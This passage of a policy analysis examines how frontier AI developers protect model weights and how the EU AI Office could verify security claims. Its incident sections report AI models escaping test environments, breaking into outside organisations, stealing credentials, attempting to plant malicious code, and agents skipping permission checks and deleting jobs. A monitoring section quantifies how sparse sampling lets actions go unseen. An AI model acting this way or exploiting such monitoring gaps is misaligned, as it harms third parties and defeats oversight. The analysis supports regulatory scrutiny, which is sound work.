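In an April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant risks with that model, but thought more capable models would require more rigour. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of major security improvements by July 2027.

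The public versions of the risk reports have become harder to evaluate. Both describe ten controls, from limits on outgoing data to hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction in its description of only one control, the requirement for a second person's approval. In August, it redacted caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. There are good security reasons for the redactions, but outsiders cannot tell how serious the caveats are.

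Outside review of the risk reports has concentrated on subjects other than weight security. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of the February report about AI that automates research. METR, which had access to unpublished material, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A similar review of weight security would be valuable, and has been somewhat easier to arrange since April 2026, when Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

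### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not name the outside attackers its controls should stop, so it makes no specific claim that events could test. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can alert security staff to interrupt it. This could help against a misbehaving model but would do much less against a criminal with a stolen password.

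OpenAI also has outsiders test its models. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the September report on the model's testing, has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. These evaluations cover the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it. Such tests help to show how dangerous a stolen copy would be, but they don't measure how well OpenAI protects the model from theft.

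Google DeepMind's framework is clearer about attackers because each RAND level it recommends refers to a particular class of attacker. But its recommendation of SL2 for a certain kind of model is not a claim that the company has reached that level.

### Independent grades

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score given on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

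| Area | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including security against theft | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The 21% for treating risks covers security, safeguards against misuse and continuous monitoring. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether security controls operate as described. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and without that definition nobody can tell whether their security is sufficient.

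Stelling and colleagues graded documents by whether a commitment was present, not by how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company with excellent security that it never described would score badly. The benchmark also came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so other experts might have weighted the criteria differently. The study's main criticism, which does not depend on the exact scores, is that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave so much discretion that an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word.

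An earlier comparison sounds more favourable. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the Code's third draft. They found passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures. This is useful evidence against the objection that the Code demanded things no company had considered. But five companies may be fewer than half of those examined, and a passage about a measure does not prove the company carries it out. The comparison was not meant to assess legal compliance.

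### Unauthorised use of an unreleased model

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because it believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group gained access on the day of the announcement, partly by using a contractor's credentials. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites.

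*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes what appears to be the same incident. According to the report, contractors at data-labelling companies gained access to the model by exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached weights or customer data. The response was fast, but by then the contractors had been able to reach the model for about two weeks.

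The incident does not contradict Anthropic's claim about ASL-3 security, because that claim is about theft of the weights. The Code's security commitment also covers unauthorised access, so a signatory that justifies only its protection against theft has left out the route these contractors used.

Another disclosure was more damaging to Anthropic's credibility, although it concerned filters against misuse. In May 2025 the company announced filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate a model's answers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

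*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the setting which turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The filters presumably worked where they ran, but for eleven months this published safeguard did not apply to a large group of users. A control that protects model weights could have a similar gap, so a company should check where each control applies as well as how well it works.

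### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The breach involved three models and took only hours, as Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). In one case, Claude took credentials and a database of internal data.

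The two companies' controls failed in different ways. OpenAI's models used an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment. In Anthropic's case, the environment was never isolated, because the outside company running it had mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

Even a small failure rate can cause such incidents when a company runs so many tests. An environment that fails once in 20,000 runs would fail about seven times in 141,006.

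Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the three incidents, since they took place in another company's environment. That is fair, and the incidents do not disprove its claim about protecting weights from thieves, but the company also acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When it reviewed recent internal tests, it found no model that had broken out of a sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found several incorrect settings that models had made use of. The Code lists sandboxes as a defence against a model that copies its own weights, so such mistakes would matter to a Security Goal even though no weights moved.

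Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many people in the field would see the error as sloppy. He thought a mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action.

Other developers had the same problem. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

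A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and that in ten runs models acted against real targets without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. The most serious was an attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project. The result weakens any security case that relies on a model staying within its instructions, although no developer's containment failed.

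Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and asked partners to isolate their environments, verify the isolation before each test and monitor models as they run. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It had previously rated the risk very low.

### How much the monitors see

Before these incidents, Anthropic had published unusually concrete evidence that one of its controls works. The control is an AI supervisor that looks for harmful actions by the coding agents Anthropic's employees use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the supervisor had caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle, and 98–100% of those in two smaller sets.

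The weak point was coverage. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands. If it catches 91% of the attacks it examines but examines only one action in ten, it would catch about 9% of single-action attacks. It would be more likely to catch longer attacks, because it has more chances to examine one of their actions and also reviews the steps leading up to each action it examines.

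The monitoring Anthropic described in August covered some kinds of traffic fully and others hardly at all. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in a category of traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A monitor that picks requests at random at that rate has only an 18% chance of seeing any part of a 100-request incident. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

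In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Anthropic had disclosed in its February report that some employees were not monitored, so the incident fell within a known gap. It has since extended monitoring to most of its internal use of advanced agents.

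### Business systems and a meeting room

The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a default setting in Anthropic's publishing software made nearly 3,000 internal documents public, including drafts about the model Claude Mythos. In October, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by researchers at the security start-up Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages.

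Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion by Cathedral that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

Anthropic's public claim about weights covers neither event. The Cathedral intrusion is mildly encouraging because the separation between business systems and weights appears to have held, but this is weak evidence, since the researchers may not have tried to reach the weights. Internal messages can also help a later attacker by revealing who has access and how approvals work.

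TechSpot reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI engineer had been accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Measures that protect weights, such as encryption and requiring a second person's approval, would not stop someone from recording a conversation.

### How the failures came to light

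Several of these failures came to light by chance or through outsiders. Anthropic began reviewing its test runs two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The unmonitored agents were noticed only because they deleted other people's work.

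Most of the failures that became public in 2026 left visible traces. A theft of model weights may leave none, so these failures are weak evidence of whether a developer would detect such a theft.

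## What can the AI Office demand, and what has it demanded so far?

The AI Office can act without waiting for a company to disclose a security failure. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly, order changes, take a model off the EU market and fine the provider. By early December it had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information.

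The AI Office tries informal discussion first. The European Commission calls these technical dialogues with providers its first tool of choice for assessing compliance, and it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to show that it complies with the Act, including the security duty in Article 55. According to Mondaq, each request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

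The AI Office can use this power to fill gaps in a Model Report. It can ask for the attack paths, test results and common points of failure that the Code does not expressly require, if it needs them to judge whether the protection is adequate. In the Larkfield example, a request to list every way of bypassing the second approval would have revealed the emergency account.

A provider that ignores a request faces the same maximum fine as one whose security is inadequate. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a further request if a company does not reply, after which the company risks a fine.

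### Evaluations

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office, or independent experts it appoints, to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

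The Commission's access may include source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline in a formal decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would therefore struggle to justify demanding the weights if an ordinary interface were enough for the test.

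The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging that could record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could watch the tests and prepare its model to pass them. But logs also help the provider notice that someone is copying its weights, and an evaluator who has an employee's access but isn't logged is a new insider risk. The regulation allows the Commission to require this only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Evaluators could usually let the provider keep monitoring outgoing traffic, because this can reveal a theft without revealing much about the tests.

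Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements. It must also consider whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with a provider, and what contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these links automatically disqualifies an expert, but the provider may object if it believes the expert isn't independent or qualified.

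A legal right of access may not be enough in practice. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had heavily restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official thought this could happen again. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had pointed out that model access would become mandatory from August 2026. But a company whose government forbids that access would have to break either EU rules or those of its home country.

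### Corrective measures and removal from the market

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. Withdrawing a model from the EU market does not affect a copy that has already been stolen. The power is more useful as a threat, because a company that could lose its European customers has a strong reason to fix its security.

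The article is oddly drafted for security problems. In the text adopted in 2024, the general power to order a provider to comply refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not to Article 55. To order better security, the Commission would have to use its power to require risk mitigation, which it can use only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. The AI Office therefore cannot order a company to add a control based only on a weak Model Report.

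A negotiated solution may be quicker. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. For example, a company could commit to move a particular log to a separate server by a set date. A commitment this specific avoids the vagueness that made the FTC's order in *LabMD* unenforceable. The company also does most of the drafting, and it knows its systems best.

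In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must have initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The regulation implements two provisions of the Act, on arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A provider could argue in court that neither authorises the Commission to stop a launch.

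### Fines

Article 101 sets the maximum fine for model providers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Some news reports give a maximum of 7%. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, for example, gives it as the maximum for the whole Act. That figure applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, not to the duties of model providers.

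The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Suppose the company could save €40 million a year by leaving out a security measure. If it cared only about money and expected the maximum fine whenever the Commission caught it, leaving out the measure would pay only if the yearly chance of a fine were below about 7%. The chance of detection is therefore more likely to be a problem than the size of the fine.

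The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer, a deadline it can extend on a reasoned request. The answer may be up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence in annexes. Fifty pages is enough for a good security argument, but 21 days is very little time to write one from scratch, so a company that has kept its reasoning up to date has a large advantage.

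The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement was continuing, from the day it ended. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten. A company that deletes its security records after five years might therefore be unable to defend its decisions in year eight.

### Protecting the company's secrets

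A provider's answers would help an attacker, so the regulation restricts who may see them. The Commission generally may not disclose business secrets or other confidential information that it obtains for its proceedings. It can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a redacted version of the document. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential.

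A provider accused of an infringement has a right to see the evidence, which may include documents from its competitors. It receives redacted copies of the documents cited in the findings. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full file, and the Commission can withhold particular documents even from them in exceptional cases. If the AI Office used one developer's security report to show that another's was weak, the second developer's own engineers would see only the redacted version, which protects the first developer but makes the comparison harder to rebut.

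### Do the powers cover a company's wider security?

The Commission can demand any documents it needs to assess compliance with Article 55, so its requests can cover attacks that reach the weights through an office laptop, a supplier or a bribed administrator. Its power to inspect systems directly is narrower, because Article 92 concerns evaluations of a model, and the implementing regulation gives access to the elements of that model and the infrastructure that hosts it.

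| Part of the company's security | Can the AI Office demand documents? | Can evaluators get direct access? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the servers that host the model | Yes | Yes, expressly |
| System that controls staff access to the weights | Yes | Probably, because evaluators may receive an employee's level of access |
| Backups and training clusters | Yes | Unclear if they do not host the model under evaluation |
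| Office laptops, email and business software | Yes, where they offer a route to the weights | Doubtful |
| Background checks on staff | Yes, subject to data protection law | No express power |
| Data centre buildings | Yes | No express power to enter |

The Act provides for inspections of premises and interviews with staff, but Mondaq describes these powers under Article 75a, which concerns AI systems (the products built on models). The AI Office supervises such a system when the same company makes both the system and its model, as with many chatbots. It might therefore enter a developer's offices, but only to investigate the chatbot. It is uncertain whether the Office could use what it learned there about how the developer protects the model's weights.

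This gap is serious because people and business systems are often the easiest targets for attackers. To assess these, the AI Office may have to rely on the company's written answers and the threat of a fine for false ones. An express power to inspect premises and interview staff under Article 55 would be a sensible addition to the Act.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests in the week of 24 August 2026. Euractiv and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) both reported them on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of Saturday 29 August is too late. It probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports the Commission's public statement of 1 September.

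Sources also disagree about how many companies received questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 were asked about copyright, in addition to the developers asked about security. Borak and The Star put the total at more than 30. Virkkunen's later figures support the second version. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she said on 9 October that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had been asked about safety, and about 20 about copyright and training data.

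Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and above all how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with security recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission accompanied its requests with guidance on how to carry out external evaluations.

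A request does not mean that the Commission suspects the recipient. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Boursorama reported that several providers had complied with the Commission's demands by early October, but the Commission did not name them. The answers are confidential, so outsiders do not know whether the AI Office has accepted or rejected any provider's explanation of how it protects its weights.

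### From questions to investigations

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the hacking incidents during their tests before announcing them in July. Officials left open whether they would follow up formally. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and had sent them formal requests, according to Constantin.

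cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission had at first refused to name any recipients. Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. On the same day, the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the Commission.

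*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission went on to ask both companies how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The questions also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* mentions two requests to each company and dates their replies to 24 November. No other source confirms either detail.

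The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although several outlets described these exchanges as an investigation. On 4 December, Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* carried a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open them that month or in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies.

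The Commission can already request information, evaluate models and require measures without opening proceedings. Proceedings are the formal route to a fine, but they can end without one. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's online platform law, suggests that a fine would take time. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's obligations taking effect, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

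Politics could slow it further. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both companies are American. An open letter summarised by Uuk, however, urges EU leaders to follow up the requests with every available power, up to fines and removal from the market.

The planned cases concern the hacking incidents, so they would not directly test whether either company protects its model weights from theft. They could still clarify what counts as adequate containment, which matters for a model that might copy itself out of the company's systems.

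### Does the Act apply to a model still in testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the law therefore does not apply to these tests.

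The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that limit probably does not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A company that meant to keep its model in a simulation was not running such a trial.

The exemption covers activity before a model goes on the market, so it offers much weaker protection to a company that was testing a model it had already put on the market.

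#### The Commission's answer

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, similarly said on the record in Boursorama's report that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's internal market. This explains why the Commission asked both companies about effects in the EU.

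But Article 2(8) contains no such condition. It exempts an activity based on when it takes place, whatever its consequences. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, have said that the Act does not apply to research and development or to tests. They want to close what they see as a loophole, but a company could quote their statement in its defence.

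The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if the article covered nothing that happened during that stage. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The duty to notify the Commission about a powerful model can also arise during training, so at least one of the Act's duties can apply before launch.

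The Code and the Commission's guidelines support the same reading, since both cover a model's whole lifecycle, including the time before launch. But neither document can extend the Act, and only the Court of Justice can settle what it requires. Until then, signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that what they promised to do before launch went beyond their legal duty.

#### What the dispute means for stolen weights

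The scope of the exemption matters even more for theft than for escaped models. A company's most valuable weights are often those of a model it has not yet released. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies such a model three months before its planned launch. On the lawyers' reading, the AI Act did not require the company to protect the model at that time.

The official's test is hardly better. It would bring the model under the Act only once the theft had affected the EU market, when it is too late to prevent the theft. An intelligence service might also use the copy secretly for years, and nobody could then show an effect on the market.

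One way to reconcile the texts is to read the security duty as starting at launch but covering earlier conduct. To place a model on the market, the provider would have to show that it had protected the weights since pre-training. This reading fits the Model Report, which is due at launch, and would discourage carelessness during training. But it would not cover models that companies never release, which may include some of the most dangerous.

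The safest solution would be for the EU legislature to amend Article 2(8) so that its exemption no longer covers the security of models above the training threshold. Researchers could still experiment freely, but their employer would have to protect the weights during the experiments.

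## How could a regulator tell whether the claim is true?

Once a provider has explained its security, the AI Office has to decide whether to believe the explanation. Its methods could range from a day of reading to months of attacks on the company by professionals. All of them are better at exposing false claims than at confirming true ones, because nobody can try every attack. It makes sense to start with the cheapest, since a claim that careful reading shows to be false doesn't need an expensive test.

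### Reading for gaps and contradictions

A reader can check a company's statements against each other in many ways. If a Model Report states that nobody can read the weights without a second person's approval, but the company's emergency plan lets an engineer restore access alone at night, at least one of the documents is wrong. The registry of weight copies should include every data centre from which the company serves the model. A team of five cannot properly investigate 2,000 alerts a day, which is 400 each.

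A regulator can refute a claim by reading it if it contradicts itself, leaves out an attacker or lacks evidence, but reading cannot establish that the company does what it describes. A consistent report is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because a company can have a language model remove the contradictions before submitting it.

### Sampling the records

The next step is to compare the claim with the company's records. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer in the earlier example, approved 2,000 requests for access to its weights last year, and the AI Office checks 60 of them at random. If 100 approvals broke the rules, the chance of missing all of them is about 5%, but if only one did, the chance of missing it is 97%, and a single improper approval may be enough to let someone steal the weights.

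Random samples expose common failures but usually miss rare ones. To find rare ones, the Office should also check the most suspicious entries, such as every use of an emergency account and every approval for someone who resigned soon afterwards. The Office should choose the entries itself, because a company would be tempted to pick entries that make it look good.

A sample drawn from a log also cannot include an event that nobody logged. The Office could partly address this by starting from a different record, such as a list of every large transfer from the storage system, and looking for the approval that should match each one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, warns that audits based on samples can reveal sloppiness but may miss long-running concealment.

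### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews help show whether staff follow the written rules. An inspector might ask a manager and two engineers, separately, what happens if the approval system breaks at 3 a.m. If the manager describes a two-person procedure and the engineers describe a shared password, staff are not following the written procedure. At Larkfield, an interview with any of the six engineers who maintain the access system might have revealed the emergency account.

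Staff cannot report a flaw they don't know about, and they may say little with a company lawyer in the room. The AI Office also has no express power to require interviews about a model's security, so it would need the company's cooperation.

Whistleblowers can report problems that an inspector would not think to ask about. The chairs of the Code's drafting, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition, recommended a dedicated channel with anonymous communication, response deadlines and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. Those rules matter here because almost everything about how a company protects its weights is confidential. The Commission opened an anonymous reporting tool for the AI Act in November 2025.

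For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers who disclose theft or hidden use of computing power. Rewards would cost little if nobody came forward, but they could attract false accusations. The Office should check any report before relying on it, and should not take a lack of reports as evidence of good security.

### What certificates cover

Companies that cite an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report have considerable control over what the auditor examined.

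Under ISO 27001, the company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there, chooses its controls and explains which of the standard's listed controls it left out. A certification body checks that the company works this way, with a full audit every three years and smaller ones in between.

SOC 2 is an American type of audit report. The company describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm assesses them against published criteria. The report always covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also assesses how well they operated over a period, usually three to twelve months.

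Both let the company set the scope, so a certificate for its chatbot service may not cover the research servers that hold its unreleased models. Neither specifies what kind of attacker the controls must stop. Brundage and colleagues consider ordinary security auditing mature, but they find that outside assessment of how well companies protect model weights is far less developed. They warn that an auditor can correctly find that a public product is well protected, yet overlook weaker systems behind it.

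The AI Office should therefore ask for the documents behind the certificate, particularly those that show its scope, the omitted controls and any failures the auditor recorded. These can show that a claim is false. For example, if the auditor found that former employees kept their access for weeks, the company cannot truthfully say that it removes access on the day they leave.

A certificate also depends on the auditor's honesty. In March 2026 an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of inventing evidence and writing conclusions that auditors simply approved (*Delve*, 2026). Delve denies this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that it supplied only standard templates.

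Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports had essentially the same text, including the same grammatical errors, and that all 259 Type 2 reports claimed no security incidents. Cyber Matters considers the latter almost impossible, but its likelihood depends on how common incidents are. If each company had a 5% chance of an incident, the chance that all 259 had none would be about one in 590,000. At 1% each, it would be 7%. The repeated text is more suspicious because, although templates could explain much of it, an auditor's findings about hundreds of different companies should differ.

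A customer who received one of these reports had nothing to compare it with, but the AI Office receives documents from several developers and can compare them.

### Inspecting the systems

An inspector with access to the systems can check facts directly. If the company claims that twelve people can read the weights, for example, the inspector can have an administrator display every account with that access, compare the accounts with the company's list, and search the storage for unlisted copies.

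An inspection covers only the systems the inspector sees on the day of the visit. An inspector who examines only the best-known version of a model may miss a less protected copy in a customer's data centre. Inspection also cannot rule out software flaws that nobody has discovered.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which cover safety as well as security. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

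| Level of assurance | Duration | Estimated cost | What the audit can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice |
| 2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence and failures of basic security controls | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
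| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware suppliers |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.5% as much as a $200 million training run, so a developer spending that much on training would have little reason to object to the price.

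### Simulated attacks on banks

The most demanding method is to have professionals attack the company. EU banks already undergo such tests under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation on digital security in finance. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to these "threat-led" tests, explains that they imitate a whole attack on a particular organisation, including its people and procedures, while ordinary penetration tests look for technical flaws, often in a single system.

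The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

**Who chooses the scenario?** An outside intelligence firm spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and what they could find, such as leaked passwords or ways into its buildings, and then proposes scenarios. The bank appoints a small control team to manage the test. After hearing from the supervisor's test managers, the team's leader selects at least three scenarios, of which at most one may be based on an imagined future threat. The supervisor must approve the scope of the test, the intelligence report and the plan of attack.

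The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) requires banks that the ECB supervises directly to use outside testers. An external team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. The supervisor can block the bank's choice. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and the bank's defenders don't know that a test is under way. Larkfield's security team, by contrast, knew which week its exercise would happen.

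If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the defences further inside.

The supervisor's test managers follow every phase of the test and receive updates at least weekly. Afterwards they receive the testers' report, which covers the targets reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, any help the testers were given, and why each successful attack worked. The defenders write their own report on what they detected. The bank must also submit a summary and a plan for fixing each weakness, including who is responsible.

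The supervisor then confirms in writing that the bank conducted the test properly. This does not certify that the bank's security is good, and the test is not graded pass or fail. A separate supervisory team assesses the results and the plan for repairs.

Such tests find many weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests under a similar British scheme, in which the testers' tactics succeeded 469 times. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as weak passwords, systems without the latest updates, and helpdesks that did not check who was calling. The same firms had rated their own handling of information about threats above their targets. Those ratings covered only one part of security, but they are a reason to be careful with self-assessments. According to Mondaq's *Cyber resilience in financial services*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority considers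 threat-led tests the most effective way to find unknown weaknesses.

The AI Act does not require tests like these, but a developer could make a binding commitment to the AI Office to run one. The target could be a harmless file as large as the weights and kept behind the same protections, so that the testers never handle a real model. One scenario should begin with a researcher's account, and the scenario for an imagined future threat could involve an AI model that tries to copy itself out.

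Such a test can still crash live systems or expose confidential data, and the testers learn a lot about how to steal from the company.

### What a failed attack proves

If the testers steal the file, the claim that people like them could not do so is false, but if they fail, how much the regulator can conclude depends on how many times they tried.

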